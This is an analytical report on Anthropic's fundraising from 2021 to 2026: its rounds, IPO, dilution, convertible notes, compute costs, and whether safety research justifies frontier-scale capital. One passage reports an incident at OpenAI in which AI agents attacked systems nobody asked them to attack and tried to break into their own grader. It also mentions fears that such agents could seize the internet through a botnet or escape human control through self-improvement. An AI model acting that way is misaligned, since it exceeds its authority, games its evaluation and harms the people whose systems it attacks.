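# Anthropic's fundraising, 2021 to 2026: the case for frontier capital and what each raise committed the company to

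## What Anthropic is and how its kind of company raises money

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops and sells Claude, a family of large language models (systems that learn from large amounts of text to write, program and answer questions). Seven former employees of OpenAI, the laboratory that later released ChatGPT, founded the company in early 2021. That May, it raised $124 million from a small group of private investors. In November 2026 it held its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Ruwitch reported in *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026) that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion, which is more than 650 times the amount raised in May 2021.

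Anthropic received roughly $79.4 billion of that. It sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares, priced at $83 each, while earlier shareholders sold the rest and kept the proceeds (Anthropic, 2026). The share price valued the whole company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026).

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company whose directors are legally required to balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose and the interests of those affected by its conduct. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing US law requires before a public share sale, states its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

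Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had been OpenAI's vice president of research, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, had been its vice president of safety and policy. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* names the other five founders as Chris Olah, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown. AI Business's *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) reports that at least nine OpenAI employees followed the Amodeis out of the company.

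Accounts of why they left differ in emphasis. In an interview published in Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Dario Amodei described a group inside OpenAI with an unusually firm belief that models keep improving with more compute, the computing capacity used to train and run them. The group also believed that scale alone does not give a model its values, so developers must work on safety too. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he told Chang (2026) that their disagreements with OpenAI about safety would not have been enough on their own to make him leave, and that he had stopped trusting OpenAI's leaders and doubted their honesty. A Wall Street Journal investigation, carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, reports personal grievances as well as safety concerns. According to the summary in The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself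 as the antidote to OpenAI's tobacco industry approach*, Amodei felt sidelined, on one occasion over a meeting with Barack Obama, and tried to limit the influence of OpenAI's Greg Brockman over the language models.

These accounts are compatible, though much of the testimony comes from one side. The 2023 version matters most for the company's finances, because people who expected more compute to keep producing better models, and who wanted to do safety research on those models, would need a great deal of money. In its first funding announcement, Anthropic (2021) earmarked the $124 million for "computationally-intensive research" and mentioned no product.

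Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. It now sells Claude by subscription, through an interface that lets other companies build it into their own software, and in tools such as Claude Code, which writes and edits programs. It sells mainly to businesses. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that by the time of the October 2026 filing, 11,900 customers each brought in more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. Amodei told Chang that models cost so much to create that their developer has to be a company with a business model. He said Anthropic chose business customers because consumer products that rely on advertising reward engagement and even addiction.

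### Selling a company in slices

A young company that spends more than it earns can borrow money or sell part of itself. Lenders want interest and some assurance of repayment, which start-ups can seldom offer, so most start-ups sell shares. They do this in rounds, each a negotiated sale of new shares to a limited set of investors at an agreed price. The investors' cash goes to the company. Rounds are customarily named by letter. Anthropic raised $124 million in its Series A and a further $580 million in its Series B.

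A hypothetical company has 90 shares, and its founder owns 45 of them. An investor agrees that the company is worth $90, or $1 a share, and pays $10 for 10 new shares. The investor now owns 10 of the 100 shares, or 10% of a company worth $100. The original $90 is the pre-money valuation, and the $100, which includes the new cash, is the post-money valuation.

The founder still has 45 shares, but they now make up 45% of the company, down from 50%. This fall in ownership share is called dilution. The shares are still worth $45, at $1 each, but they give the founder a smaller claim on later profits and, where shares carry votes, less voting power. If the company then does well and raises $20 at a pre-money valuation of $180, the founder's stake falls again, to 40.5%, but 40.5% of a $200 company is worth $81.

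In late May 2026, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion "including the investment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). This valued the company at $900 billion before the investment. If all the money bought new shares, the investors got about 6.7% of the company, and an existing 10% stake shrank to about 9.3%. Investors paid only $65 billion; the $965 billion valuation comes from applying the price of their shares to the whole company.

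Amodei described the dilution from raising money as "very small" in his interview with Chang, and at such high valuations he is right. The higher the valuation, the smaller the share of the company its existing owners give up for each dollar raised. This gives the company a reason unrelated to safety to raise more than it needs to pay its current bills.

Investors in private rounds usually ask for preferred shares, which rank ahead of the common shares that founders and staff hold. Preferred investors typically get their money back first if someone buys the company or it closes. Suppose a buyer pays only $40 for the invented company after its first round. If all the shares were common, the investor's 10% would bring $4 and the founder's 45% would bring $18. With preferred shares, the investor takes back the full $10 and the other 90 shares divide the remaining $30, so the founder gets $15.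 When the company does well, the investor gets more by converting the preferred shares into common ones and taking 10% of the total. An IPO normally triggers that conversion.

Investing in Anthropic does not necessarily bring voting power. The company has a class of non-voting shares, Class N, held mainly by strategic investors, meaning investors that also do business with it. A trust with no financial stake in the company can elect most of its board.

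A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares on agreed terms. It suits an investor who wants a lender's protection if the company fails and a shareholder's gain if it succeeds, or who wants to invest before a share price has been agreed. It can also cause a company to record a loss when its shares rise. Suppose an investor lends the invented company $10 with the right to swap the loan for 10 shares. If the shares rise to $5 each, that right is worth $50. A company that carries the note at its current value must then record a $40 loss, even though it has paid out no cash.

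Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Oreskovic attributes most of the loss to the accounting for convertible notes. The loss for the first half of the year was $80 billion. Tully calculates an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion by excluding the notes and several other items, and operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash. The adjusted figure somewhat overstates the company's profitability because it leaves out pay in shares, which is a cost to the owners. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the notes had in effect already converted. The net loss is therefore a poor guide to whether Anthropic can cover its expenses, though it gives an idea of how much the note holders gained as the share price rose.

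Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so $1 billion in one month makes a run rate of $12 billion. It is a projection, but people often quote it as if it were sales. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't really understand the risks* gives Amodei's figures for Anthropic as $100 million for 2023, $1 billion for 2024 and $9 billion to $10 billion for 2025. The 2025 figure can hardly be the year's sales. Anthropic took in $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025, so the final quarter would have had to bring in at least $6.5 billion, and the quarter after that brought in only about $4.7 billion. Amodei called the $10 billion "annualized" on the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2026.

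For a company growing this fast, a run rate overstates revenue for the past year and may well understate it for the next. The Decoder put Anthropic's run rate at $14 billion in early 2026, less than half of what the company took in by the end of September.

### Paying for compute before the sales arrive

An ordinary software company writes a program once, copies it for almost nothing and rents more servers as it gains customers, so its costs follow its sales. An AI developer has to commit to spending much earlier, because training a model requires a large block of computing capacity before anyone knows how good the model will be or what customers will pay for it.

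The cost of training a model also keeps growing. Researchers first measured scaling laws, the regular improvement of models with more computation and data, when a model cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train. Amodei recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that he and his colleagues expected the trend to continue up to models costing $10 billion.

Serving customers also takes compute, and data centers take a year or two to build, so a developer must order capacity based on a forecast. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025) reported that Amodei called this a "real dilemma." He gave an example on the Dwarkesh Podcast, in which revenue starts 2026 at $10 billion a year, keeps growing tenfold each year, and reaches $1 trillion by the end of 2027. A company that ordered $1 trillion a year of compute on that assumption would go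 bankrupt if it took in only $800 billion, or if the growth came a year later than expected.

He also gave a toy model with invented round numbers. A developer pays $100 billion a year for compute. Half of the compute serves customers and brings in $150 billion, and the other half trains new models, which leaves a profit of $50 billion. If customers want less than expected, the idle capacity goes to research and the profit disappears. If they want more, profit rises and research gets less compute. On this view, profit depends heavily on how wrong the forecast was and in which direction.

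Amodei also described how a developer can make a profit on each model and still lose money. In his example, a model costs $1 billion to train. The following year it earns $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it makes $2 billion over its life. But that year the developer also spends $10 billion training the successor, so the company as a whole loses $7 billion. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, objected that the developer has to train the successor, because a company that stopped training would enjoy its profits for about two months and then no longer have the best model. Amodei agreed that training the next model is part of the business, but said that the cost of training will level off at some point. Unless and until it does, a developer can't keep the profit on each model if it wants to stay at the frontier, meaning among the makers of the most capable models.

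Anthropic's 2026 results show how hard forecasting is. The company had planned for tenfold growth a year, Amodei told Chang, but revenue more than tripled in the first quarter, a pace that would compound to about eightyfold a year. In the third quarter, by Mowshowitz's figures, sales rose 45% over the previous three months, which compounds to a little over fourfold a year, well below the plan. Revenue per dollar of infrastructure cost rose from under 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to about $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tully.

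Selling shares helps with this problem because bills for reserved capacity fall due whatever customers do, and shareholders, unlike lenders, have no date on which they can demand repayment. Amodei calls fundraising a buffer against uncertainty, and the balance sheet fits that description. By October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count. Much of that cash had only just arrived, so it does not prove that earlier rounds were unnecessary. But most of the money was there to back future spending. Tully puts the total of seven infrastructure contracts in the filing at $630 billion, and Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of that.

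Anthropic's case for raising such sums is that its safety work depends on being at the frontier. A laboratory with $124 million could not have bought the compute behind the models of 2026, so a company that meant to build them needed much more. It is harder to say how much more, because the same money also paid for growth, a margin in case forecasts were wrong, and a lead over rivals. In return, investors acquired claims on the company's future, and Anthropic committed to buying from its suppliers. This report examines whether being at the frontier requires capital on this scale and what Anthropic owes in exchange for it.

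## The argument that safety work needs frontier models and frontier money

Anthropic's case for raising so much money has five premises. The company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have argued for them in separate essays and interviews since 2023. Put together, they run as follows:

1. Powerful AI is coming, whoever builds it.
2. Researchers can do some safety work only on the most capable, or frontier, models.
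3. A developer at the frontier can influence its rivals' practices and the law.
4. Frontier models cost more and more to develop.
5. Only investors and customers can pay that much.

The conclusion is that people who worry about AI should build frontier models themselves and sell shares and services to pay for them. The argument can go wrong if one of its five premises is false, or if all five are true but justify far less spending than Anthropic has planned.

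### Whether powerful AI would come anyway

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) is the fullest early statement of the argument. It starts from the growth in computation behind the largest models, which had been about tenfold a year, and from the scaling laws that several of the founders had worked out for such models in 2019. Anthropic estimated that OpenAI's GPT-3 used about 250 times as much compute as GPT-2, and that the best models of 2023 used about 50 times as much as GPT-3. The company expected roughly another thousandfold increase over the next five years. It concluded that broadly human-level AI had a better than 10% chance of arriving within a decade, but conceded that the whole picture might be "completely wrongheaded" and that its own line of work might bias it.

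A trend like this shows what happens if developers keep buying compute. The first premise also requires that they would keep buying it whatever Anthropic did. Amodei supports this with a claim about what others would do, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building the technology deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He added in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing development is neither feasible nor desirable.

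Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects the idea that anything about AI's future is inevitable. He thinks new technologies develop where the money is, and that regulation changes where the money is. He also points out that Anthropic was by then winning the race Amodei was warning about. This is the strongest objection to the premise, because a company that sets the pace can't treat it as independent of its own actions.

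In the 2023 essay, Anthropic wrote that it must make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. It also wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and begun deploying it only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It said it generally did not publish its research on making models more capable. Delaying Claude's release put Anthropic behind OpenAI, which released ChatGPT to the public first, in November 2022.

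The premise was therefore more convincing when Anthropic was small. If the seven founders had stayed out of the business in 2021, OpenAI and Google would hardly have slowed down. By 2026 Anthropic was one of the companies the others were trying to match, and Amodei accepts that "being ahead also accelerates the field". His answer is that the danger from AI depends on how developers train, test and restrict their models, so the question is whether the total risk is lower with Anthropic than without it. That is the right comparison, though nobody can observe the world without Anthropic. It also means that "someone else would have built it" is not a sufficient argument, because Anthropic has to do something useful with its place at the frontier.

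### Research that needs a frontier model

In 2023 Anthropic called the need for safety research on frontier systems a major reason for its existence. It gave several reasons for thinking that researchers can't learn what they need from small, cheap models, though it accepted that in principle they might. The most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety techniques work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles. Researchers also have to find out how a technique's effects change as models grow, since the aim is to make future models safe. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of that will have to come from studying them.

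The company argued that paying to use someone else's model wouldn't be enough. A researcher who sends questions to a model over the internet sees only its answers. The researcher needs the model itself to examine the computations inside it, or to retrain it and see how its behavior changes.

The same essay contains some of the best evidence against this premise. Anthropic's work on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a model's inner workings, grew out of earlier research by some of its staff on vision models. The company then moved to small language models, where it found a mechanism that seemed to explain a significant part of their ability to learn from examples in a prompt. To study deception, it planned to deliberately train small models to be deceptive, because they were too weak to be dangerous, and it ruled out doing the same with models that could cause serious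 harm.

Anthropic replies that such research only starts with small models. It hoped to measure how tendencies like deception vary with model size, so that it could anticipate their sudden appearance in larger models. That requires a series of models of increasing size, with the largest somewhere near the frontier.

Amodei made a stronger claim in September 2026. He wrote that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were incapable of significant deception. Slowing down to work on their alignment, or how well their behavior matches what people want, felt to him like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He called current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". This is a good argument for studying the models of 2026, but it fits badly with Anthropic's 2023 case, because the models he compared to bacteria were the frontier models the company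 then said it needed. If Amodei is right, much of what Anthropic bought with its early spending was a place at the frontier three years later.

An incident at OpenAI shows what researchers can learn from later models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the program grading their work. By Amodei's account, individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success. No small model of 2023 could have behaved like that. But METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of the incident, which shows that researchers can learn about a frontier model without owning it.

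Amodei wants more of this kind of access. He has committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, from groups such as METR, and giving them roughly an employee's access to its training processes as well as its finished models. If that works, the case for owning a frontier model weakens, because independent researchers could do much of the same work at another company for a tiny fraction of the cost.

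Karpf doubts that it will work. He argues that evaluators who have a desk at Anthropic but earn a fifth of its salaries would eventually apply for jobs there, and he compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited. Banks also have supervisors on their premises, but only because governments require it. Karpf is criticizing self-regulation, but his argument also gives some support to Anthropic's second premise. If outside researchers see only what a company allows, there is a case for safety-minded people owning the model. Anthropic's founders had tried working inside someone else's laboratory and left. The alternative is government-required access that a company can't withdraw, which independent researchers do not have today.

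So the premise holds in a modest form. Some safety research needs close access to very capable models, and outsiders can't yet count on getting it. In 2023, Anthropic worried that the most safety-conscious researchers would only ever work with systems "far behind the frontier". A laboratory slightly behind the frontier would have addressed that concern.

### The race to the top

Amodei calls Anthropic's intended effect on other companies a "race to the top". In November 2026 he explained that this means showing that a careful company can also be successful, so that rivals copy its practices. He said it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Rivals can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and they may also have to match its standards to attract the same staff. Its published analyses of risk should also help the public supervise the whole industry.

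Amodei's most concrete example is recruitment. When a candidate joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He doesn't name the practices or the companies, so this is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible and would work even on a rival that cared only about hiring.

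The influence on law is easier to document. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei lists three state laws that Anthropic helped pass: SB 53 in California, RAISE in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. The idea behind them is that developers should disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents, so that lawmakers have better evidence when they write stricter rules. Amodei now wants such rules, including a government power to block the release of models that fail independent tests, much as aviation regulators can ground aircraft. He also wrote that other AI companies had come around to positions Anthropic had advocated for years.

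The 2023 essay said little about how any of this would happen. In *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the essay, Matuschak complained that it never explained why other laboratories would take notice of Anthropic's safety research. Matuschak also objected that it ignored incentives. Founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate, and a company that claimed it would resist owed readers a justification. The later essays partly answer the first complaint. On the second, Amodei has come close to agreeing with his critics. Quartz reported that in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he described the trillions of dollars at stake in AI as a "trap".

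Dubach (2026) points out in *Two Anthropics* that similar safety frameworks at rival laboratories do not prove that Anthropic caused a race to the top, since shared regulatory pressure could also explain them. Testimony from inside a rival would be better evidence, especially about a practice that no law required. Amodei's recruitment story would be that kind of evidence if someone at a rival confirmed it.

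The record on legislation is ambiguous in a different way. According to Karpf, Anthropic supports only regulation that gives it an advantage, such as requiring the whole industry to adopt tests that it already performs. But a company sincerely trying to start a race to the top would also adopt a practice, show that it's affordable, and then ask lawmakers to make everyone follow. The laws may improve safety in either case, so the third premise doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives. Karpf thinks Amodei means what he writes, but that his concern comes second to his commercial ambitions.

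Reputation matters more here, because the recruitment mechanism only works while people who care about safety want to join. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Adler was describing only people he knows, so his remark doesn't measure opinion across the field. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over safety in September 2026, joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision and had sought to make AI companies compete on safety. Still, if the view Adler described spreads among researchers, Anthropic will find it harder to use hiring to put pressure on anyone.

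Amodei writes that a race to the top works better for the leading company, which can do more to pull others upward, but that it still works to some extent from behind. The third premise is therefore a reason to be as far ahead as possible, but being ahead also speeds up the field. Amodei calls this a real tension and believes that Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy overall. He does not say how to weigh the influence on other companies against the acceleration, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure either.

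### What Anthropic told investors in 2023

A month after *Core views* appeared, TechCrunch obtained documents that Anthropic had prepared for investors. According to VentureBeat's summary of the report, the company was trying to raise as much as $5 billion over two years to compete with OpenAI and enter more than a dozen major industries. In the pitch deck, Anthropic reportedly told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 could be too far ahead for anyone to catch in later cycles.

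The company with the best model could keep its lead by attracting the most customers, spending their payments on more compute, and using that compute to produce the next best model. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, thought along similar lines to Anthropic. In an internal email that VentureBeat also quoted, he wrote that the first company to introduce a product becomes the long-term winner simply because it started first.

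To do its safety research, Anthropic had to avoid falling far behind, but its pitch to investors required it to be one of the few companies that finished in front. The public case for a race to the top also depends on rivals staying in the race and improving their behavior, whereas the pitch promised investors that rivals would drop out of contention.

There are ways to reconcile the two. A company with a secure lead could slow down and test its models for longer, so winning would be a kind of safety strategy. Or Anthropic may have meant only to keep out newcomers while staying level with OpenAI or a little behind it. The second reading is strained, because the documents described OpenAI as the rival to take on and an investor would naturally have understood "anyone" to include it.

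*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the forum of effective altruism (a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good through evidence and reason), contains a more serious charge. It alleges that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors, staff and others the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models and would not push the frontier. Anthropic later released models, beginning with Claude 3 Opus, that it described as advances on the frontier, and allegedly never clearly acknowledged a change of policy. An impression is weaker than a promise, and memories of private conversations are hard to check. But the restraint Anthropic described in 2023 could easily have created such an impression, while an investor who had seen the pitch deck would have formed a very different one.

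In May 2023 Anthropic announced a round led by the venture firm Spark Capital. According to Fast Company Middle East, the stated purposes were to support work on "helpful, harmless, and honest" AI and to pay for new products, safety research, more staff and help for business customers. These purposes are compatible with the aims in the pitch deck. A pitch deck is sales material, so it is poor evidence of what Anthropic's leaders privately expected. A public essay about safety is also meant to persuade and deserves the same caution.

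The deck's forecast has so far been a poor description of the leading companies. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter of 2026, and that its models were weaker relative to competitors' for a time. A company can apparently lose ground among the leaders within months. The forecast could still prove right about newcomers, who may find the leaders impossible to catch without tens of billions of dollars.

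### Why investors and customers pay for it

Anthropic expected costs to grow. In 2023 it observed that training a large model still cost far less than scientific projects such as the Hubble Space Telescope and the Large Hadron Collider, and inferred that costs had a lot of room to grow.

In June 2026, days after Anthropic filed confidentially for its IPO, its president, Daniela Amodei, told a Bloomberg conference that training AI models is "a very capital-intensive business", according to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Daniela Amodei on AI capital requirements*. She said companies advancing the frontier face a large upfront cost to train their models and run them for customers, so over time they will need access to capital. She thought the public market "very well suited to that", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic President Says Training Costs Drive AI Companies Toward Public Market*. This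 reasoning would apply equally to a developer with no interest in safety, so the safety part of the argument has to rest on the earlier premises.

The argument takes rising costs as a premise, but Anthropic helps cause them. The frontier is relative, so the cost of staying there depends on what rivals spend. When Anthropic raises money and trains a better model, its rivals need more money to keep up, and then so does Anthropic. Each company can truthfully tell its investors that the frontier has become more expensive, and each is part of the reason. Anthropic could reply, probably correctly, that Google and OpenAI would keep spending without it. But that reply repeats the first premise and shares its weakness, since it was more plausible when Anthropic was small.

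Governments paid for both Hubble and the Large Hadron Collider, so the comparison with them suggests an alternative that Anthropic did not pursue. In the same essay, Anthropic argued that a wide range of public and private actors should support safety research. A publicly funded laboratory could in principle train large models for that research and would owe investors nothing. But no government had offered Anthropic funding on that scale, and philanthropists could not have matched the $141 billion it had raised by October 2026. For a private company that has already decided to build frontier models, the fifth premise is close to fact.

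Anthropic's S-1 combined the safety case with the investment case. On the first page, the company describes its legal form as consistent with its commitment to AI safety, and NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes the prospectus's warning that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society". Mowshowitz objected that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He thinks the company did this because it wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as normal as possible.

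Mowshowitz also takes the core business plan in the S-1 to be "closing the loop". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that the phrase refers to a future stage at which AI agents can build and train new models themselves. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic claims in the filing that it will lose to rivals if it does not get there. This is one reader's interpretation, and companies use such filings to warn shareholders about everything that might go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. But the claim makes economic sense, because if AI can do the work of AI researchers, a company that automates its research first may improve its models faster than those that haven't, and a small lag could become a large one.

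Anthropic also describes this development as especially dangerous. In *When AI builds itself*, the company wrote that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, might increase the risk of humans losing control over them. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that developers must pursue it "very carefully, if at all", and in November he proposed legal speed limits to prevent the full version. If Mowshowitz is right, investors are paying Anthropic to approach what its chief executive wants the law to restrain. Anthropic would have to answer that it can approach it more safely than others, which is again the race-to-the-top argument.

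### How much frontier is enough

None of the five premises contains a number. Suppose, using invented figures, that training the best model costs $10 billion and matching last year's best costs $1 billion. A laboratory that wanted only to study how capable models behave could spend the $1 billion and accept being a year behind. If it spent another $9 billion, it could see new kinds of behavior sooner, have more influence over rivals and lawmakers, and sell a better product.

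The best defense of the extra spending is that AI now changes a great deal in a year. Amodei believes that it has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one at OpenAI could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, a laboratory a year behind would be studying each danger after it had arrived. This is a serious reason to stay close to the frontier, and a stronger one than Anthropic could have given in 2023, but it does not require Anthropic to have the best model on the market. Most of the research would still be possible with a model a few months behind, and outside evaluators with good access could cover some of the gap.

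Anthropic has safety-related conditions under which it would stop. In a 2023 essay, it described a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe, and said its job would then be to prove this and sound the alarm. The company also planned to commit to developing models beyond a certain capability level only if it could meet safety standards. Amodei wrote in 2026 that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. But Anthropic acknowledged in the 2023 essay that the signs of a pessimistic scenario may be sudden and hard to spot, and that the worst cases might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. It would therefore probably have to judge which scenario it was in after it had raised and committed the money.

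Yang reports in *Anthropic：高昂的计算成本是推动IPO的主因*, a Chinese article on the June conference, that Daniela Amodei also said Anthropic does not want to buy more compute than it can use effectively. This is prudent, and it is the closest thing to a limit on spending, but the limit is commercial. Customer demand determines how much compute a company can use effectively, so the limit rises as demand grows, whether or not more spending makes anything safer.

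On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei said that the company's stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing", NPR reported. A company with plenty of cash can delay a release that a poorer one would have to rush. Dubach, however, argues that commercial scale increasingly sets the safety mission against revenue, customers and geopolitical competition. Both effects can be real, because the promises a company makes to raise cash also make it harder to delay.

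Those promises are the main reason Anthropic needs to match the leader. It could still do its research if it lagged somewhat, and Amodei thinks it would keep its influence too. Customers would leave sooner, which is why Dwarkesh Patel estimated that a company that stopped training would have only about two months of profits. Investors in the IPO were paying for profits many years away, and those profits depend on customers choosing Anthropic's models again each time a rival releases a better one.

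## How much frontier models have cost Anthropic

Anthropic kept its accounts private until October 2026, so there was little evidence beyond leaks and interviews to test its claim that frontier models cost more and more. Its IPO filings now allow a better test. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from a draft that Reuters saw and Dina (2026) summarized in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. The figures for 2026 come from the public filing and its November amendment, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) and *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

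| Period ($ billion) | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Operating loss | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 0.4 | about 2.4 | 2.98 | n/a |
| 2025 | 4.6 | 7.33 | 8.06 | 42 |
| First half of 2026 | 16.3 | 8.9 | 0.69 | 80.7 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | about 9.8 | 0.57 | 23.3 |
| First nine months of 2026 | 33.2 | about 18.8 | 1.26 | 104.0 |

The operating loss is the amount by which the cost of running the business exceeds its revenue. The net loss also includes items such as interest and changes in the value of the company's liabilities.

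The 2024 figures are estimates, calculated from reports that revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 and compute spending tripled. The third-quarter compute figure is also an estimate, based on the 58% of revenue reported by Dina (2026) in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, reports an operating loss of $536 million for that quarter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and EconoTimes both report $567 million, which is probably right.

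The sales figures also confirm that Amodei's much higher revenue numbers for 2024 and 2025 were run rates.

### Serving customers and developing models

Only the cost of developing models tests the premise directly, because the cost of serving customers rises with sales.

Two reports seem to disagree about how much Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) puts the total at 55% of the company's $16.3 billion in revenue, or about $8.9 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives $2.4 billion for serving customers and another $9.7 billion for computing and infrastructure used in research and development. Kahn's figures add up to $12.1 billion, over $3 billion more than Zinner's total.

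The $9.7 billion can't all be compute, because it exceeds the whole compute bill. It is probably everything Anthropic spent on research and development, including researchers' pay. The $2.4 billion is much more plausible as the compute cost of serving customers. It is 27% of the compute bill, and Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that serving customers took less than a third. That leaves roughly $6.5 billion of compute, most of it for developing models, and about $3.2 billion of research spending on staff and other things.

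On these figures, Anthropic took in almost $7 for every dollar it spent on serving customers. A year earlier, going by Kahn's growth rate, it spent about $1 billion on serving them and took in less than $1.2 billion. Over the same year, its spending on compute for development grew about fivefold, from roughly $1.3 billion to $6.5 billion. In Amodei's toy model, an AI developer splits its compute evenly between customers and training, but Anthropic's split was closer to $1 for customers for every $3 for development.

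This is good evidence that development became more expensive for Anthropic, though it doesn't give the cost of any one model. Research and development spending can include failed experiments, safety work and training runs for several models at once. In Amodei's toy model, research and development also uses capacity that customers turn out not to want. This leftover capacity was probably a small part of the total in 2026, since Anthropic was short of capacity by the summer.

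### How fast the bill has grown

In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates the company's compute spending at $433 million for all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

So the premise that costs keep rising is right. But Epoch's estimate includes the cost of serving customers, and it measures what Anthropic chose to spend, which may be well above the minimum it needed to reach the frontier.

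Anthropic's compute costs have fallen relative to its revenue, from about six times revenue in 2024 to 1.6 times in 2025 and just over half in the first half of 2026. According to Zinner, the prospectus attributes the latest drop to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity that Anthropic had already reserved.

The third quarter interrupted this trend. Tully's figure of $2.08 in revenue per dollar of infrastructure implies a compute bill of about $5.6 billion in the second quarter, and the bill rose by more than $4 billion in the third, partly because of higher prices. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but demand was higher than it expected and it had to buy more on short notice at a premium. Deutscher describes this as a $5 billion charge, which is probably the full price of the short-notice capacity and not just the premium. If the premium alone had been $5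 billion, Anthropic would have bought less compute than in the second quarter while selling nearly 50% more.

Nolan reports that Anthropic expects to replace this capacity with cheaper long-term supply. Much of the third-quarter jump came from a demand forecast that was too low, so it is weak evidence about the cost of frontier models.

By June 2026, Anthropic had probably not yet trained the kind of $10 billion model that Amodei and his colleagues had expected, since it had spent about $6.5 billion on all development compute in the previous six months. Its spending on all compute in the third quarter ran at nearly $40 billion a year, which makes a $10 billion model now plausible. In Amodei's worked example, which he meant as an illustration, training costs rose tenfold from one year to the next, about twice the growth Anthropic actually saw. He also expected the cost to level off at some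 point, but it had not by September 2026.

Anthropic's own spending plan turned out to be far too low. In December 2025 it told investors it would spend $180 billion on renting servers by 2029, according to Long's *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*, a Chinese article that draws on reporting by The Information. By September 2026, its announced deals could cost up to $517 billion over about a decade. The two figures cover different periods and kinds of spending, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain fully. Long attributes the buying mainly to demand for Anthropic's Claude Code and Cowork products. If so, the plan grew largely because customers wanted more of the existing service, and only partly because better models had become harder to make.

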